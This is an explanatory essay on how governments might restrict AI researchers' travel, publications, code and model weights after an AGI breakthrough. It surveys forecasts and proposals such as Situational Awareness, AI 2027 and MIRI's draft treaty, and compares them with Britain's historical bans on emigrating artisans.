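# Government Crackdowns on Advanced AI: Travel Bans on Researchers, Bans on Sharing Code, and How Plausible They Are

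## What would a government crackdown on advanced AI consist of?

In a government crackdown on advanced AI, states would impose coercive restrictions on the people who build AI and the knowledge they work with, after a breakthrough that makes human-level AI look real or near. Researchers would need permission to travel abroad, or could not go at all. They could no longer publish certain methods or code. Companies would have to keep their most capable models away from foreigners, or from everyone outside a list of approved users. Unlike ordinary regulation, which can take years of drafting and consultation, a crackdown would arrive within days or months of the breakthrough.

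Parts of such a crackdown already exist. In 2026 China required AI specialists to seek permission to travel. For 18 days that year, the United States required a licence for any foreign national to use two AI models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Neither government presented its measure as a response to human-level AI.

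### What would set it off

The scenario starts from a belief about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions differ, so a government that wants to act when AI reaches AGI has to pick one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts psychologists' tests for people to measure ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though newer models have since overtaken both.

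Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale instead. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" can also achieve exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If he is right, a state that acts at minimal AGI will move years before one that waits for full AGI. States took an interest in the idea early on. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition that came out of work on international security and covered systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

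A government would probably react to an event before anyone had settled which definition it met. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt (2012) call such an event an AGI Sputnik moment, which they define as a technological achievement that makes the prospect of useful human-level AGI, in the short to medium term, "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". The name refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which showed non-specialists that space technology worked and set off the space race.

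That definition doesn't require AGI to exist. Goertzel and Pitt consider a moment that turns out to be largely illusory because technical bottlenecks block further progress, and a crackdown could follow such a false alarm. AGI could also arrive inside a closed laboratory with no public moment, in which case nothing would prompt a crackdown until word got out. Besides restricting research, a government might naturally fund it. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *AGI Sputnik Moment*, Goertzel coined the phrase in a 2011 interview and hoped that a striking demonstration would bring in money for AGI research. Sputnik itself led both superpowers to spend heavily on space. A frightened government may well subsidise its laboratories and restrict them at the same time.

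### How AI capability leaves a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that achieves the same performance with a tenth of the usual computing power. This is an algorithmic insight, an idea that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train and that people can share in a paper or carry in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a tenfold saving is worth a little over two years of ordinary progress, so rival laboratories and foreign governments would want the method badly.

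The simplest way to obtain a secret method is through a person. An engineer who knows it might take a job abroad or explain it to a friend over dinner. Some insights consist of tens of thousands of lines of code and are hard to carry off, but others fit in a few sentences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that a key part of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They consistently ranked human sources (bribed staff, planted job candidates, employees who talk too freely) as the top threat.

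Papers and code spread the method more widely and more precisely. Once the laboratory's researchers describe it at a conference or post code that implements it, anyone with enough computing power can try it, and nobody can take it back. Even an unpublished method is recorded in code, design documents, slides and chat messages on many machines, and a spy might gain access to any of them.

The laboratory will also have used the method to train a model, which can get out too. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a digital file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Thieves may copy the file, or the developer may release the model as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Such releases help researchers study safety and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. But the *International AI Safety Report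 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out that nobody can recall open weights after release, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that they can run the model where no one monitors it. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

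Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model at once, without doing any research. Stealing the method gives the thief nothing to run, but a thief who also has chips, data and capable engineers can use it to build better models for years.

Finally, competitors can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. Most customers use advanced models remotely, sending requests over the internet and getting answers back. Anyone who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but competitors can use it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.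 Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China at the time, and it wrote that the laboratories went through resellers. The attributions are Anthropic's own, and the company has an interest in making them because it campaigns for export controls, but the mechanism is not in doubt. In the running example, distillation would give a rival a model with some of the new model's skills, but not the recipe for training the next one.

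### Matching measures to routes

A state can use exit bans, which forbid people to leave the country, to keep them from taking the method abroad. A ban can name individuals or cover a whole profession, whose members then need permission to leave. Entry and visa limits keep foreign researchers from coming to learn the method. Citizenship rules for laboratory staff go further, since they exclude foreigners who already live in the country and may already work at the laboratory.

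American law already has a tool of this last kind. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad or to foreigners. *Deemed exports*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that an oral briefing or a site visit can be enough. If the government put the new training method on its control list, the laboratory could need a licence before a foreign engineer joined a meeting where colleagues discussed it. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, so they could learn the method freely, and only an exit ban would keep them in the country afterwards.

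The equivalent measure for papers and code is review before publication, in which authors submit a manuscript or program to an official who may refuse to let them publish it. A government order that forbids publication in advance is called a prior restraint, as distinct from a penalty imposed afterward. Ordinary export licensing mostly doesn't restrict open science, because the licensing office exempts fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as it notes in *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. A crackdown would have to narrow that exemption or bypass it.

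To control a model's weights, a government would need to ban their open release, require licences to send them abroad, and set security rules that make them harder to steal. Controlling remote use would also require limits on who may use the model, so the company would have to find out who its customers are.

| Route | What leaves in the example | Measure that would block it | What still gets through |
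|---|---|---|---|
| People who move or talk | The method, in an engineer's head | Exit bans, entry and visa limits, citizenship rules for staff | Phone calls and messages; leaks by citizens |
| Papers and code | Instructions that any skilled team can follow | Pre-publication review, bans on sharing code | Private conversation; whatever is already public |
| Model weights | One finished model | Bans on open release, export licences, security rules | The method itself; copies already downloaded |
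| Remote use | The model's answers, which a rival can distil | Limits on who may use the model | Users behind false accounts |

How much of this works depends on timing. If the state acts while only a dozen people know the method, an exit ban, a citizenship rule and a publication ban might together contain it for a while. Each fails alone, because an engineer who can't leave the country can still explain the method on a video call, and one who can't publish can still emigrate. Once the method is published, it is too late to protect it, and the state can only restrict the weights, access to the model and the supply of chips. Restricting chips still matters then, because a rival can't do much with the method without computing power.

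No measure in the table stops a foreign laboratory from finding the method by itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others stay unique for years, and a government will seldom know in advance which kind it has. Outsiders can sometimes work out a method from a model's behaviour. The crackdown may also help them, because when a laboratory suddenly goes silent, its rivals can see roughly where to look. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of dangerous AI, suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that governments watch for foreign experts who drop out of public view or stop publishing.

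Laboratories could impose many of these restrictions on themselves. The RAND study describes five levels of security. The fourth, which should withstand standard operations by leading state hacking groups, includes review of staff publications and strict policies on international travel. The fifth should plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, with about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion behind it. It includes travel restrictions, staff vetting, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. The study does not recommend such protection for any particular insight. A laboratory could dismiss an engineer who traveled abroad without permission, but it would need the state to stop the engineer at the border.

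### Keeping a lead or stopping development

A government might take these measures either to stop rivals from catching up while it continues development at home, or to halt or slow development everywhere, including at home. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario for each purpose. In their "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to keep others from doing so. In their "Halt", the world agrees on a moratorium and enforces it. They favour the halt and consider the race unacceptably dangerous, but they observe that export controls, secure weights and secrecy about methods would serve both purposes.

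A state could impose the same travel ban whether it wants to keep its lead in AI or stop development. If it wants to keep its lead, it bars the engineer who knows the tenfold method from leaving so that the method stays in the country, and the engineer goes back to work on the next model. A state that wants to stop development has forbidden that work, and it keeps the engineer at home because another country might still allow it. Observers could tell which aim the state has by whether training runs continue at the laboratory, but not from the travel ban alone.

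Keeping methods secret would also help enforce a halt, even if every country had signed up. Barnett and Scher's halt depends heavily on governments monitoring large collections of AI chips. A method that cuts the computing power needed to build a dangerous model by a factor of ten also cuts the number of chips needed to build it in secret. If the method spread, inspectors would have to monitor far smaller installations.

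Controls meant to keep a national lead and controls meant to stop development have different standards of success. A ban that delays a rival by a year may be worth having for a government that wants to keep its lead, even if the secret eventually gets out. A halt that covers most countries can fail because one country keeps building. An argument against one kind of control therefore may not apply to the other. Goertzel and Pitt's objection, that nations without a ban would press ahead while others held back, applies to bans meant to stop development. A government that wants to keep a lead would press ahead too, and would cite the same rivalry as its reason for acting. Barnett and Scher's argument that a national race raises the risk of war counts against controls meant to keep a lead, but is a weak objection to a moratorium that the rivals have agreed on. Practical objections are more likely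 to apply to both kinds of control. For example, an exit ban can't contain a method that can be explained over the phone, whatever the ban is for.

The aims also sometimes conflict. A state in an AI race wants to hide its laboratories' work from foreigners, but a halt requires states to see enough of one another's projects to trust that work has stopped. Barnett and Scher ask whether tight security could do harm for that reason. Immigration policy is difficult even for a state with a single aim. If it wants to stay ahead, it has reason to welcome foreign researchers, whose talent adds to its lead, but also to keep them away from the methods they would come to work on.

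A government racing to build advanced AI could also later decide to halt development. Barnett and Scher point out that a halt would be easier to carry out if the United States had already gathered its AI development into one national project, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. Travel bans and publication rules adopted during the race could then stay in force during the halt.

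## Who has predicted or proposed such restrictions, and in what form?

Most of the detailed writing about such restrictions comes from a small circle of former AI-company employees and AI safety researchers. Some forecast that governments will impose controls, mainly to keep a lead over China, while others propose controls to slow or stop AI development. Few of them say much about travel, and several rely on secrecy that the laboratories already practise.

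### Forecasts of controls to keep a lead

The best-known forecast is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development between late 2026 and 2028. In his scenario, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the core research team of a few hundred people moves to a secure location. He expects the arrangement to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalisation.

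Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to reach a consensus gradually as models improve, rather than after a single breakthrough. He expects some frightening demonstrations in the process, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems by itself. He also thinks the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American laboratories is a likely trigger. He compares the change of mood to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid-19 to shutting down within a few weeks. The comparison is good evidence that governments can move fast once they are frightened, but weaker evidence that AI will frighten them, because a pandemic fills hospitals even if officials don't understand the disease.

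*Lock Down the Labs*, an earlier chapter of the series, would have all research staff work in a SCIF, the American term for a facility built to handle highly classified material. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes such sites as having thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no link to outside networks, and zones where staff may not carry a phone or even a fitness tracker. Aschenbrenner would add extreme vetting, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He doesn't explain whether staff would lose the freedom to leave the site, the job or the country, though only the last would be an exit ban.

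By his account, the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances, so he worries about leaks and doesn't call for a law against publishing. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed to know how to implement any given breakthrough. He would separate those few from everyone else and watch them closely, and he wants the government involved partly because it can threaten leakers with prison. He is less strict about open-weight models and expects companies to keep releasing ones that lag a couple of years behind the best.

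Aschenbrenner describes all this as a prediction, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option, so his forecast is partly advocacy. He wants laboratories to tighten security early because, he argues, Washington will eventually demand a "security crackdown", and strict measures will slow research far more if laboratories have to adopt them all at once. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the series to alert the American elite to AI as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted it to the Soviet threat. The period he gave for the project has only just begun.

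In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a similar story month by month, with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. In the story, China moves first. Its leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and over the following year the best researchers merge into one collective led by DeepCent. The government builds a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and highly secure housing and offices. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there, and the researchers eventually relocate there too. This restricts their movement, although *AI 2027* presents it as a way to pool talent and computing power as much as to guard secrets.

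The American government in the scenario is slower to act. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. The president has just decided against nationalising the company, because advisers warned that this would destroy its ability to produce valuable advances. By May, officials agree that AGI is probably imminent, and they worry that employees could pass on many of the company's methods in conversation. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must now get a security clearance within two months, and most do. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and people who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. In August the government wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy, who isn't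 a Chinese citizen, so a ban on hiring Chinese citizens wouldn't have kept the spy out.

OpenBrain doesn't announce AGI to the public until July, two months after the clearance rule. Officials act on private briefings, so the crackdown happens without the AGI Sputnik moment that Goertzel and Pitt describe. It also does little to slow OpenBrain, which can spare the staff because AI systems do most of the research by then. If AI does take over research in this way, governments will lose less by excluding people. They will also gain less by stopping researchers from leaving, because a stolen model could do much of the work a defecting engineer would have done.

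Some AI safety writers expect quieter government pressure. Officials might visit the leading labs, ask for regular updates, and mention in passing that export laws already cover technology with military uses. A company's lawyers might doubt that those laws apply to its models, but few companies would want to challenge a government that believed national security was at stake. Officials could then gradually move from monitoring the labs to vetoing their decisions. Outsiders might not notice such a crackdown, because companies would appear to withdraw papers, and researchers to cancel trips, by choice. Those who find the idea attractive argue that fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances of an accident or misuse, but they admit that a crackdown could also intensify the race with China and put dangerous power in a few hands.

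### Analyses of a state-run project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government runs AGI development directly, without judging whether such a project is likely or desirable. Drawing on interviews with experts, the paper recommends seven safeguards, partly because staff in a sealed facility can't easily warn anyone outside it. One is a dissent channel for technical staff who see a safety risk, with a surrogate speaking for them to keep them anonymous. The channel must resolve complaints as well as record them. The paper also recommends whistleblower protection for staff who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, and a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, that could refuse to let the project train a new model.

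In *AI 2027*, the clearance process removes the people who would use such a channel. Officials who screen out likely leakers will tend to exclude the people most worried about safety, so a project that needs both secrecy and honest warnings would have to deliberately protect them.

Hastings-Woodhouse also describes how the US government might shut down private competitors without outlawing their research. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and can control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government directed enough computing power to its own project, other companies would have none left to train frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that lawyers and scholars dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

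In their research agenda, Barnett and Scher base their national-project scenario on the accounts of Aschenbrenner and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They rate its risk of misuse by terrorists and others as low, since few people would have access to the most powerful models. But they rate its risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of human control over AI as high. For their preferred halt, they rate authoritarian rule as a medium risk and the others as low. These ratings are the judgement of two people who already favour a halt. They do show a limit of a crackdown of Aschenbrenner's kind, though, which would keep model weights from terrorists but wouldn't make the model itself safe.

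Barnett and Scher also describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which the great powers hold back from building the most advanced AI because each expects the others to sabotage the attempt. This works only while security is good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival states to see one another's progress and disrupt it. A thorough crackdown would be dangerous in this scenario, because a state that could no longer see into its rival's project might fear the worst and attack it.

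### Proposals for controls to stop development

Barnett and Scher's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have set out in the most detail what a halt would require. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with methods like today's would cause human extinction. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, with a warning that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

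Article IX of that draft would require each country to have an agency that stays in touch with people who work close to forbidden topics, tells them where the limits are, and penalises those who cross them. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. If an engineer working on a permitted medical system happened to find a much cheaper way to train AI in general, the engineer would report it to the agency, which would contain it and inform the treaty's international research office. The article is mainly about banning research, but it would also prevent some results from being published.

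Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, develop the idea into a full draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training according to the total number of arithmetic operations that it uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would prohibit training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many.
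- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would work under monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could train freely.

One proposal would ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The drafters start with chips because chips are easier to police than ideas. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML makes. But better methods would steadily weaken limits on chips, because they cut the computing power needed for an equally capable model about threefold each year, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. By their calculation, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. If methods improved for two more years, a developer would need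 only a ninth as many operations to get an equally capable model, and the same 16 chips could finish in under three months. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be enough to produce such a model.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years of normal progress at once. An approach to AI outside today's methods might need far less computing power from the start. For these reasons, they would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would undermine the agreement's inspections. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and try to keep theirs narrow by exempting specialised uses such as self-driving cars and listing methods that developers may use freely.

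To enforce this, states would have to keep track of the people with the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check the training runs that the agreement still allows, because an unfamiliar algorithm would show that someone had been doing banned research. The proposal includes visa bans and economic sanctions to put pressure on countries that stay outside the agreement or break its rules. The visa bans are not meant to keep a country's own researchers at home.

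Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and centralises chips. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, would hold unprecedented power. Their argument depends on superintelligence being feasible and fairly near. Someone who doubts that would see a definite loss of liberty in exchange for protection against a speculative danger, while anyone who accepts their figure of at least a 10% chance of extinction would probably accept the interviews too.

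A country acting alone to ban AGI research would first have to define the offence. Lawmakers could define it by purpose, as the law already does when it uses intent to distinguish murder from other killings. But a laboratory could claim to be building a scientific assistant that happened to be good at everything. Supporters answer that a ban needn't close every loophole. Many researchers want to publish their work and have society approve of it, so illegality alone would drive some of them to other subjects. A ban would probably discourage university researchers more than staff at a secret state laboratory, who have official approval and don't expect to publish. The MIRI drafters consider a national ban inadequate. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

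The MIRI agreement is meant to be ready for when leaders become alarmed, and no particular event would trigger it. Its drafters propose starting with transparency measures and tightening the rules in stages. In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will did not exist.

### Plan A and the argument over researchers' speech

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since proposed almost the opposite policy on ideas. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the trigger as several "Mythos moments", named after the Anthropic models known for their hacking ability. These convince the US government that it is losing control of events. It also believes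 that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes joint regulation and China agrees.

The two governments regulate the large computing clusters used to train AI, and they prohibit the explosive progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. But developers have to publish what goes on in frontier training centres, including model designs and training techniques, while the data centres that serve customers stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this part of the plan, arguing that people could find out which methods are frightening and stop using them. Openness also removes one reason to race, since a company can't profit for long from a discovery it has to share.

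Plan A accepts that this will spread algorithmic insights. It tries to limit the damage by steering companies towards gains from larger training runs and towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks. It also lets regulators ban a line of work once they have seen it.

In online discussion of the plan, one critic argued that it isn't enough, because researchers who can talk freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Rules for giant data centres would then hardly matter. The critic wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it a serious crime, as the United States does with nuclear weapons secrets. China and the United States would keep officials and researchers in each other's laboratories at all times, so that the two governments could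 still check on each other.

One of the plan's authors replied that such rules would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the companies' safety claims. The author was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that under the critic's scheme, both governments would know about any such algorithm and either could run it in secret. The critic accepted that the discovery would still probably end in disaster, but defended the restrictions as a way to gain time.

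Much of this dispute is about whether the important discoveries need large computers. Defenders of Plan A say that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a government that controls the clusters also controls most of the benefit from new ideas. But if a small team can find a route to superintelligence that needs little computing power, Plan A would help to publicise it. The transformer is evidence for both sides. Google's researchers published it for any laboratory to use, but laboratories needed enormous clusters to get the most out of it.

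### How the versions compare

| Version | Kind and aim | Who acts | People | Papers and methods | Models and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Forecast, partly advocacy; keep a lead | United States | Vetting, secure sites, less freedom to leave | Secret within the project | Best weights under guard; older models may be open |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Forecast; keep a lead or catch up | United States and China, separately | Clearances, dismissals and wiretaps in the US; relocation in China | Secret within the companies | Heavy security after a theft |
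| Scher and colleagues | Proposal; stop development | Coalition led by the US and China | Interviews and monitoring | Ban on research towards superintelligence | No training above 10²⁴ operations; current models stay in use |
| AI Futures Project | Proposal; slow development | United States and China, jointly | No ban on sharing ideas | Compulsory openness | Joint rules for large training clusters |

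The predicted and proposed restrictions differ most in how they treat papers and methods. A race scenario doesn't require a general publication ban, because the secrets that matter in it belong to companies that already keep them. MIRI's proposed research ban would also have to restrain academics and hobbyists who have never worked at a frontier laboratory or agreed to keep anything secret. Aschenbrenner's project involves a few hundred core researchers, who might accept restrictions as a condition of the job, whereas enforcing a ban on everyone would mean watching perhaps a hundred times as many people.

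Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predict that governments will gather the most important researchers in guarded places, or at least screen and monitor them. That would make foreign travel difficult even without a formal exit ban. Under the MIRI agreement, the location of researchers would matter less as long as every country applied the same rules. An exit ban would be useful only if some countries refused to join.

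There is more agreement about models. All four versions involve some control over the most powerful ones, whether governments guard the weights or limit the training that produces them. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough, and states also have to control how people use it, which requires more invasive measures. Governments that wait for a scare before acting would therefore have a harder job.

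These writers also agree that the American government won't leave advanced AI to private companies indefinitely, but they didn't reach that view independently. Kokotajlo and colleagues link to Aschenbrenner's chapter on security, and Barnett and Scher built their national-project scenario partly on his account. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave feedback on the MIRI agreement.

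## What happened when states stopped skilled people from leaving?

States have tried to keep skilled people at home for at least three centuries. During the industrial revolution, Britain banned its artisans from working abroad. In the twentieth century, the Soviet Union and the United States each detained a leading scientist, and the Soviet Union later refused exit visas to thousands of people. The British case is the closest to AI in one respect, because textile machinery was a commercial technology that could transform an economy, while the later cases mostly concerned weapons.

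### Britain's artisans and machines

In 1719, after the financier John Law had recruited 200 to 300 people from Britain to work in France, Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad. A recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. Artisans already working abroad had six months to come home after a warning from a British diplomat. Those who stayed away lost the right to inherit property in Britain, any land and goods they had there, and their status as British subjects. An act of 1750 raised the recruiter's penalty to £500 for each artisan and a year in prison. The government restated these rules in a notice in The Gazette in April 1814.

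Parliament also restricted equipment. The 1750 act covered tools for making wool and silk. Later acts covered machines for the cotton, steel and iron industries, along with "any models or plans thereof", according to the notice transcribed in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014). So by the 1780s Britain banned skilled people from leaving and banned the export of equipment and designs.

A magistrate could order an artisan's arrest on a sworn complaint that he was preparing to leave, and a court could keep a convicted artisan in prison until he gave security that he would stay. In practice the government found it easier to prosecute recruiters. In 1799 a court tried the businessman Lieven Bauwens and his British associates, who had allegedly told workers bound for France that they were going to Hamburg. The historian John Harris, who studied French industrial espionage in this period,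 found that recruiters feared arrest. But he also traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800.

The ban was hardest to enforce at the ports. About 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812, and customs officers had no reliable way to tell a skilled spinner from a farm labourer. Emigrants had to swear an oath, but they could lie. William Huskisson, the minister in charge of trade, told the Commons in 1824 that the law had led to nothing but perjury, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing falsely, he recited a line of satirical verse that puts the blame for an oath on whoever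 imposes it, and they laughed and wrote it down.

Samuel Slater is the best-known artisan to have slipped out of Britain. He learned to run a water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of the inventor Richard Arkwright. He decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a reward to a machine builder (Jeremy 1973, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*). In September 1789, aged 21, he sailed from London dressed as a farmer. According to *American Heritage*, he carried no drawings, and only his hidden apprenticeship contract could have given him away.

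The voyage took 66 days. The National Park Service's *Samuel Slater* recounts that in December Slater offered his services to Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant whose firm had tried and failed to build a working mill. Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System* quotes Slater's letter, in which he gave his experience of Arkwright's works as his main qualification. A year later, the firm's mill was spinning cotton.

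Brown's firm had machines before Slater arrived but couldn't make them work. Something similar happened in Philadelphia, where a mechanic tried and failed to assemble a spinning mule, an advanced British machine smuggled into the city in 1783. Jeremy concludes that in the first stage of a transfer, the hardware was of little use without somebody who understood it. That is an argument for restricting people, since a country that kept its mechanics could lose a few machines without much harm.

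The argument had weakened by the 1820s because foreigners had mechanics of their own. London engineers told Parliament that the French could copy the latest machines from drawings in encyclopaedias, while manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow thought the French would need a full-size machine to copy. On either view, France no longer depended on a single emigrant like Samuel Slater.

In 1824 a Commons committee reviewed the ban on artisans leaving the country and recommended repeal. According to its resolutions in Hansard, many able artisans had left despite the laws, and it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop those who were determined to go. The committee also reported that many artisans abroad wanted to come home but stayed away because they believed, wrongly in its view, that they had already incurred the penalties. Parliament repealed the ban that June, and over the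 next two decades thousands of British workers crossed to the Continent.

The ban on machinery lasted until 1843, so for 19 years a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that he could not legally ship there. The Board of Trade softened the ban by granting licences. It received 2,098 applications between 1825 and 1843 and refused only about a tenth of them. Its main concern was exports to Europe and the United States. Smugglers carried much of the remaining trade. They sent machines out in parts, often on coastal ships, and charged roughly 15 to 20% of a machine's value to take it to northern France. If customs officers seized a part, its owner could often buy it back for a token sum, because it was worthless to anyone else, and then export it.

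William Gladstone, who introduced the repeal, gave the Commons an estimate of what the ban achieved. According to Hansard, he said that foreign manufacturers had paid 50% more than British ones for machinery when they depended on smugglers, and 20 or 30% more once Belgium had its own machine makers. Legal imports would still carry freight and duty, so repeal would save a foreign manufacturer only 5 to 10% on a machine. Supporters of the ban themselves put machinery at about 5% of the value of the finished goods, so repeal would cut a foreign rival's costs by 0.25 to 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, even the old 50% premium had raised those costs by only about 2.5%.

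Gladstone was arguing for repeal and had good reason to make the ban look useless, but his trade figures support the view that it had helped to create a competitor in Belgium. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a boom year, and averaged £146,000 over five years. He blamed the ban for this growth and described an Italian buyer who had wanted English machines but had just ordered Belgian ones.

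Britain's laws probably slowed the spread of its technology for a while, by making recruitment risky and machines more expensive. In about 1817, after a century of restrictions, British ironmaking was still perhaps 35 years ahead of French ironmaking. The laws don't explain all of that lead, because the two countries had been at war for most of the previous 25 years and some skills were slow to learn even with a willing teacher. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster who hired Welsh workers, told a government inquiry in the late 1820s that his French recruits, who had started in their twenties, still couldn't match men who had grown up in the trade. He expected the recruits' children to match them.

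Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. In *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, which compares cotton around 1800 with computing today, he finds that the technology's spread between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant artisans. He identifies secretiveness as the greatest barrier to that spread. Mill owners built high walls and turned strangers away at the gatehouse, and artisans avoided teaching foreigners because it would eventually lower their own wages. Both groups had a direct stake in keeping the secret, unlike the customs officers who checked crowds of emigrants.

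### Pyotr Kapitsa, kept in the Soviet Union

In the autumn of 1934, the Soviet government stopped one man, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, from returning to Cambridge, where he had worked since 1921. He was visiting home, as he often did in the summer. The government wanted to use his abilities in Soviet industry and suspected that his research might be of military use to Britain. His wife returned to their two sons in Cambridge, and the family did not settle in Moscow until 1936.

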